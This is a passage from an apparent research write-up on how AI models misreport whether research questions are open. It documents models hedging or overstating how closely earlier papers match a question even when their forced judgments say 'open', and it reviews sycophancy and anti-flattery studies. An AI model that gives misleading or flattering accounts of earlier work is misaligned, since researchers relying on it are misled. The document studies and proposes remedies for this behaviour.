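A system with a small gap can still be inaccurate. Opus and Luna have the same gap, but Opus wrongly judged that about a fifth of the questions had already been studied, while Luna made no such mistakes.

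One question was whether a model can predict what personal information someone will share in a conversation from a handful of their past decisions. Sol's ordinary answer began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." When forced to choose, Sol answered NO and gave a 30% chance that the question had been studied before. The paper it had cited tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

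The systems found different papers, so Zyskind repeated the test with one shared list of papers for each question. The six systems then judged 92% of the questions open but plainly called only 52% open, a gap of 40 points. The two AI coders agreed on 78% of these answers, and a third model settled the rest. Even if every disputed answer should have counted as open, the share plainly called open would be at most 74%, leaving a gap of at least 18 points. Both coders could also have made the same mistake, which this calculation doesn't account for.

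### The pull of the closest paper

The systems often exaggerated how much of the question a cited paper had covered. To measure this, Zyskind divided each question into core parts: the task or setting, the method, the outcome and the study design. A near-match claim implies that a paper answers the question or differs from it in only one core part. On the 40 accepted-paper questions, 34 of 43 such claims were wrong, because the cited paper differed in several parts or shared only the topic.

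The systems rejected 31 of those 34 claims when they later checked the papers one at a time. Astra had graded the papers and was also one of the systems tested, but the other systems still rejected 25 of their own 28 wrong claims.

Most near-match claims about a new question will be wrong, because such a question seldom has a paper that differs in only one part. The figure of 34 in 43 therefore does not mean that models exaggerate the similarity of four papers in five. On Zyskind's altered versions of published questions, three systems described only 18% to 24% of the papers that differed in several parts as near matches. The exaggeration was concentrated on the published paper behind the altered question. When that paper differed in several parts, the systems called it a near match 48% of the time, compared with 6% for other such papers.

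To test whether the closest paper causes the hedging, Zyskind asked the altered questions twice. The first time, he gave the systems the original paper and three others on the same topic. The second time, he replaced the original paper with one that shared only its topic. Hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%, although the systems had judged the questions open in 97% of cases with the original paper and 91% without it.

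The change in hedging differed widely between developers. Hedging fell by about 50 points for each OpenAI system. Among Anthropic's systems, it fell by 12 points for Sonnet and 5 for Fable, and rose by 2 for Opus. Recall may explain part of this difference, since Anthropic's systems could recall most of the removed papers. Across all six systems, replacing the paper reduced hedging by 47 points when the system could not recall it and by 14 when it could.

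Some of this hedging may also be accurate. If a question differs from a published paper in only one part, that paper has arguably answered most of it, but acknowledging this counts as hedging. Replacing the paper reduced Astra's hedging by 80 points on questions with one changed part and by 25 points on questions with two, so much of the effect on Astra comes from questions where a hedge is easier to defend. The accepted-paper questions are a better test because their closest papers usually leave more unanswered. On those questions, removing the closest paper lowered hedging by 12 points more than removing a less related one (95% interval 3 to 20).

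Sternlicht and colleagues saw a similar pattern in some of the cases where giving a model related papers changed its verdict from right to wrong. One idea concerned visual errors that start in one AI agent and grow as other agents build on them. GPT-5.4 judged the idea novel when it was given no papers. When it was given a paper on errors that snowball within a single model, it judged that the earlier work had anticipated most of the idea.

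### Stronger models have larger gaps

Zyskind gave 22 old and new models the same papers and 120 questions, 80 of them open. He measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. More capable models judged study status more accurately (rank correlation +0.65), but they also had larger reporting gaps (correlation +0.81, 95% interval 0.55 to 0.94).

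Part of the second correlation comes from how the gap is calculated. Some older models wrongly judge open questions to be already studied, which makes their gap small or even negative. But the stronger models were also less clear on the accepted-paper questions, where the share of plain "open" answers fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.75.

The relationship is less certain among the 16 current models in the study, for which the correlation was +0.59, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.89. Several models come from the same developers and probably share training methods, so the 22 models provide less evidence than 22 independent ones would. Stronger models remember more papers, but adjusting for recall lowered the overall correlation only to +0.78, and the cause remains unknown.

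### Why study status and novelty grade need separate questions

Ordinary answers about novelty seem to mix up whether a question has already been studied with how much the idea adds. All of the questions from accepted papers were open, but only 9% of answers that graded a question's novelty at 2 out of 5 said so plainly, compared with 73% of answers that graded it at 4.

The scale in *Is this Idea Novel?* gives a 2 to minor variations of existing work and includes new combinations of known approaches under 3, so an open question can deserve either grade.

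To compare the two measures, Zyskind used the area under the curve (AUC), which shows how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen studied question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen open one, with ties counted as half:

AUC = P(studied score > open score) + ½ × P(studied score = open score)

For study status, the score is the model's stated probability that earlier work has answered the question. For the novelty grade *g*, the score is (5 − *g*) ÷ 4, so that a less novel question scores higher. Suppose a model gives two studied questions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and two open ones 0.4 and 0.1. Of the four pairs of one studied and one open question, three are in the right order and one is a tie, which counts as half. The AUC is therefore 3.5 ÷ 4 = 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

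The earlier comparison of 40 studied questions with their open versions used this measure. The average AUC was 0.84 for the stated probability and 0.52 for the novelty grade. The average grades from two of the systems may explain the difference.

| Question and papers supplied | Astra's novelty grade | Sonnet's novelty grade |
|---|---|---|
| Studied, with the answering paper | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Open, with the original paper | 2.55 | 2.62 |
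| Open, with topical papers only | 3.27 | 3.27 |
| Studied, with topical papers only | 3.42 | 2.98 |

Astra's grade depends so heavily on the papers in the prompt that, when it had only topical papers, it graded the studied questions as slightly more novel than the open ones. When Astra states a probability, it can also use its memory, which helps when the paper that answers the question is missing from the prompt.

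The instructions may have widened the difference. Zyskind used the grading prompt from *Think-Probe-Respond*, and a prompt in that study includes an instruction to set aside what the model remembers. If his grading request included that instruction, the models were allowed to use their memory for the probability but not for the grade.

Novelty grades predict reviewers' opinions better than the labels from ordinary answers do. On ideas from the RINoBench benchmark, the grades separated those that reviewers had graded 4 or 5 from those graded 1 or 2 with an AUC of 0.68. The labels had an AUC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

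When asking a model whether a question has been studied, a researcher should also avoid the word "novel", which encourages the model to mix the grade into its answer. Of the five wordings Zyskind tried with Astra and Sonnet, "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest reporting gaps, 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet.

### Why other studies find that models overrate ideas

These results don't necessarily conflict with studies in which models are too generous. In RQ-Bench, for example, Sinhahajari and colleagues found that judges gave very high scores to model-written questions, but those judges were scoring qualities such as originality and non-obviousness. A judge can rate a question highly on both and still hedge about whether someone has already answered it.

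The choice of ideas also limits which error a study can find. Every question from an accepted paper was open, so a model could only be right or make it sound too old. Studies that use only copied proposals can find only the opposite error, and neither kind of study can measure a model's overall bias.

Models also differ in how harshly they judge papers. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate conference papers. On ICLR 2025 papers, Llama 3.3 70B's ratings averaged 1.81 points above the human reviewers' on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.4's averaged 0.54 below. In *NovBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked specifically at comments on novelty. GPT-4o made fewer negative comments than human reviewers, while SEA-S, a model trained on peer reviews, made substantially more.

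One model can make both errors. Astra plainly called 42% of Zyskind's studied questions open when the paper that answered them was missing. When it had the closest paper, it plainly called only 30% of the altered versions open, although they were. A researcher could therefore get a more encouraging answer about an old idea whose source the search missed than about a new idea that closely resembles earlier work.

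### Could prompts against flattery make this worse?

To reduce flattery, researchers often tell a model to be critical. Shapira and colleagues tested a system prompt that tells the model to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and to point out flawed assumptions and missing evidence. Almost every open question has some related work, so a model told to find objections could easily present that work as a reason to doubt the idea.

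No published experiment appears to have measured the reporting gap with and without such a prompt. The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave three Chinese models 12,165 yes-or-no questions along with a user's wrong belief. Adding an instruction to judge the facts independently raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 percentage points but did not raise DeepSeek's or Doubao's. With reasoning switched off, those two models changed a substantial share of their correct answers to "uncertain". A similar change on an open question would turn a plain answer into a hedge.

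Telling a model to be strict may lower its scores without improving its judgment. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 rate 7,083 conference submissions. Its ratings were on average 1.46 points higher than the human reviewers'. Instructions to be selective, and to choose the lower rating when undecided, reduced that gap to 0.20 points, but the correlation between the model's ranking of the papers and the reviewers' rose only from 0.377 to 0.387.

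Suppressing agreement can also make a model harder to correct, for example when a researcher rightly points out that the closest paper studied a different setting. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* that methods for reducing unjustified agreement often reduced justified revisions too. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), older models trained on anti-sycophancy examples accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of users' correct answers.

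These drawbacks are not inevitable. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes reducing a Qwen model's sycophancy by changing its internal activity to make it more sceptical. The model still answered all 16 factual test items correctly. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports a method with which GPT-5.1 accepted none of the wrong hints in 500 problems but still accepted 88% of the valid ones. Both tests used questions with definite answers, which leave less room for hedging than a comparison between research projects.

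Anti-flattery prompts therefore plausibly widen the reporting gap, but this is unproven. A tester can check by collecting forced and ordinary answers to 40 recent open questions, with and without the prompt. If the forced judgments stay the same but fewer ordinary answers plainly say "open", the prompt has made the model's reports less clear. The test should also include studied questions, because a prompt could close the gap by making the model call every question open.

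Until someone runs that test, hiding the author's identity is safer than asking for harsh criticism, because it doesn't push the model to find fault.

### Building a clearer answer

Zyskind's remedy uses the model's own judgments but does not let it write the final summary. A researcher can follow the same procedure by hand:

1. Ask the model to search the literature, and save the papers it cites.
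2. Open a fresh session with the question and those papers. Ask for YES or NO, the probability that earlier work has answered the question, and the name of that work if the answer is YES.
3. Check each cited paper in a separate request, with its full text if possible. Ask which core parts of the question it covers and which it leaves unanswered.
4. Write the answer from a fixed template. Put the forced judgment first, then what the closest paper leaves unanswered, and list the other papers as related work.

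For the question about personal information, the result might read: "Earlier work does not appear to have answered this question, though there is an estimated 30% chance that it has. The closest paper tests other privacy settings and uses much more of each person's history."

With this procedure, 95% of Astra's answers plainly called the accepted-paper questions open, up from 8%. With shared lists of papers, the share across all six systems rose from 52% to 92%. Part of the improvement comes from the template itself, which opens with the forced judgment, and 92% of those judgments were already "open". Asking the model to state its judgment first and then write freely raised the share only to 63%, because its later descriptions of earlier work still made the question sound partly answered.

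Reading full papers matters in the third step. When Astra's checks used only abstracts, 62% of its corrected answers on the accepted-paper questions were a plain "open", compared with 92% when they used full texts. For Sonnet, the figures were 78% and 90%.

Rewording the prompt achieves much of the improvement with less work. Zyskind asked, "Which published studies have addressed the following research question, and what did they find?" On 30 open questions from his other sets, the share of answers that plainly described the question as open rose from 3% to 80% for Astra and from 47% to 90% for Sonnet. On 30 studied questions, both systems' answers still included every paper that answered the question.

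The template also repeats any mistake in the forced judgment. After the correction, Opus still failed to call 15% of the accepted-paper questions open because it had wrongly judged them to be studied. A plain but wrong "not studied" could do more harm than a hedge, so the researcher should keep the probability in the answer and add where and when the search was done.

It is uncertain whether clearer answers lead to better decisions. Zyskind asked other AI models to read the original answers and advise on the project. For 84% of the answers that did not plainly say "open", the models recommended explaining what the project adds to earlier work, compared with 23% of the answers that did. That is often sensible advice, and the models recommended dropping the project in response to only one of the 240 answers.

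With Opus and Astra as readers, the corrected answers reduced how often the advice was to explain the contribution, from 70% to 39%. With Sonnet and Luna, the rate fell only from 52% to 49%. Their recommendation became less common where the original answer had been unclear, but more common where it had already been clear. Human researchers may react differently from these models, and nobody has yet tested whether hedged answers lead them to abandon open questions.
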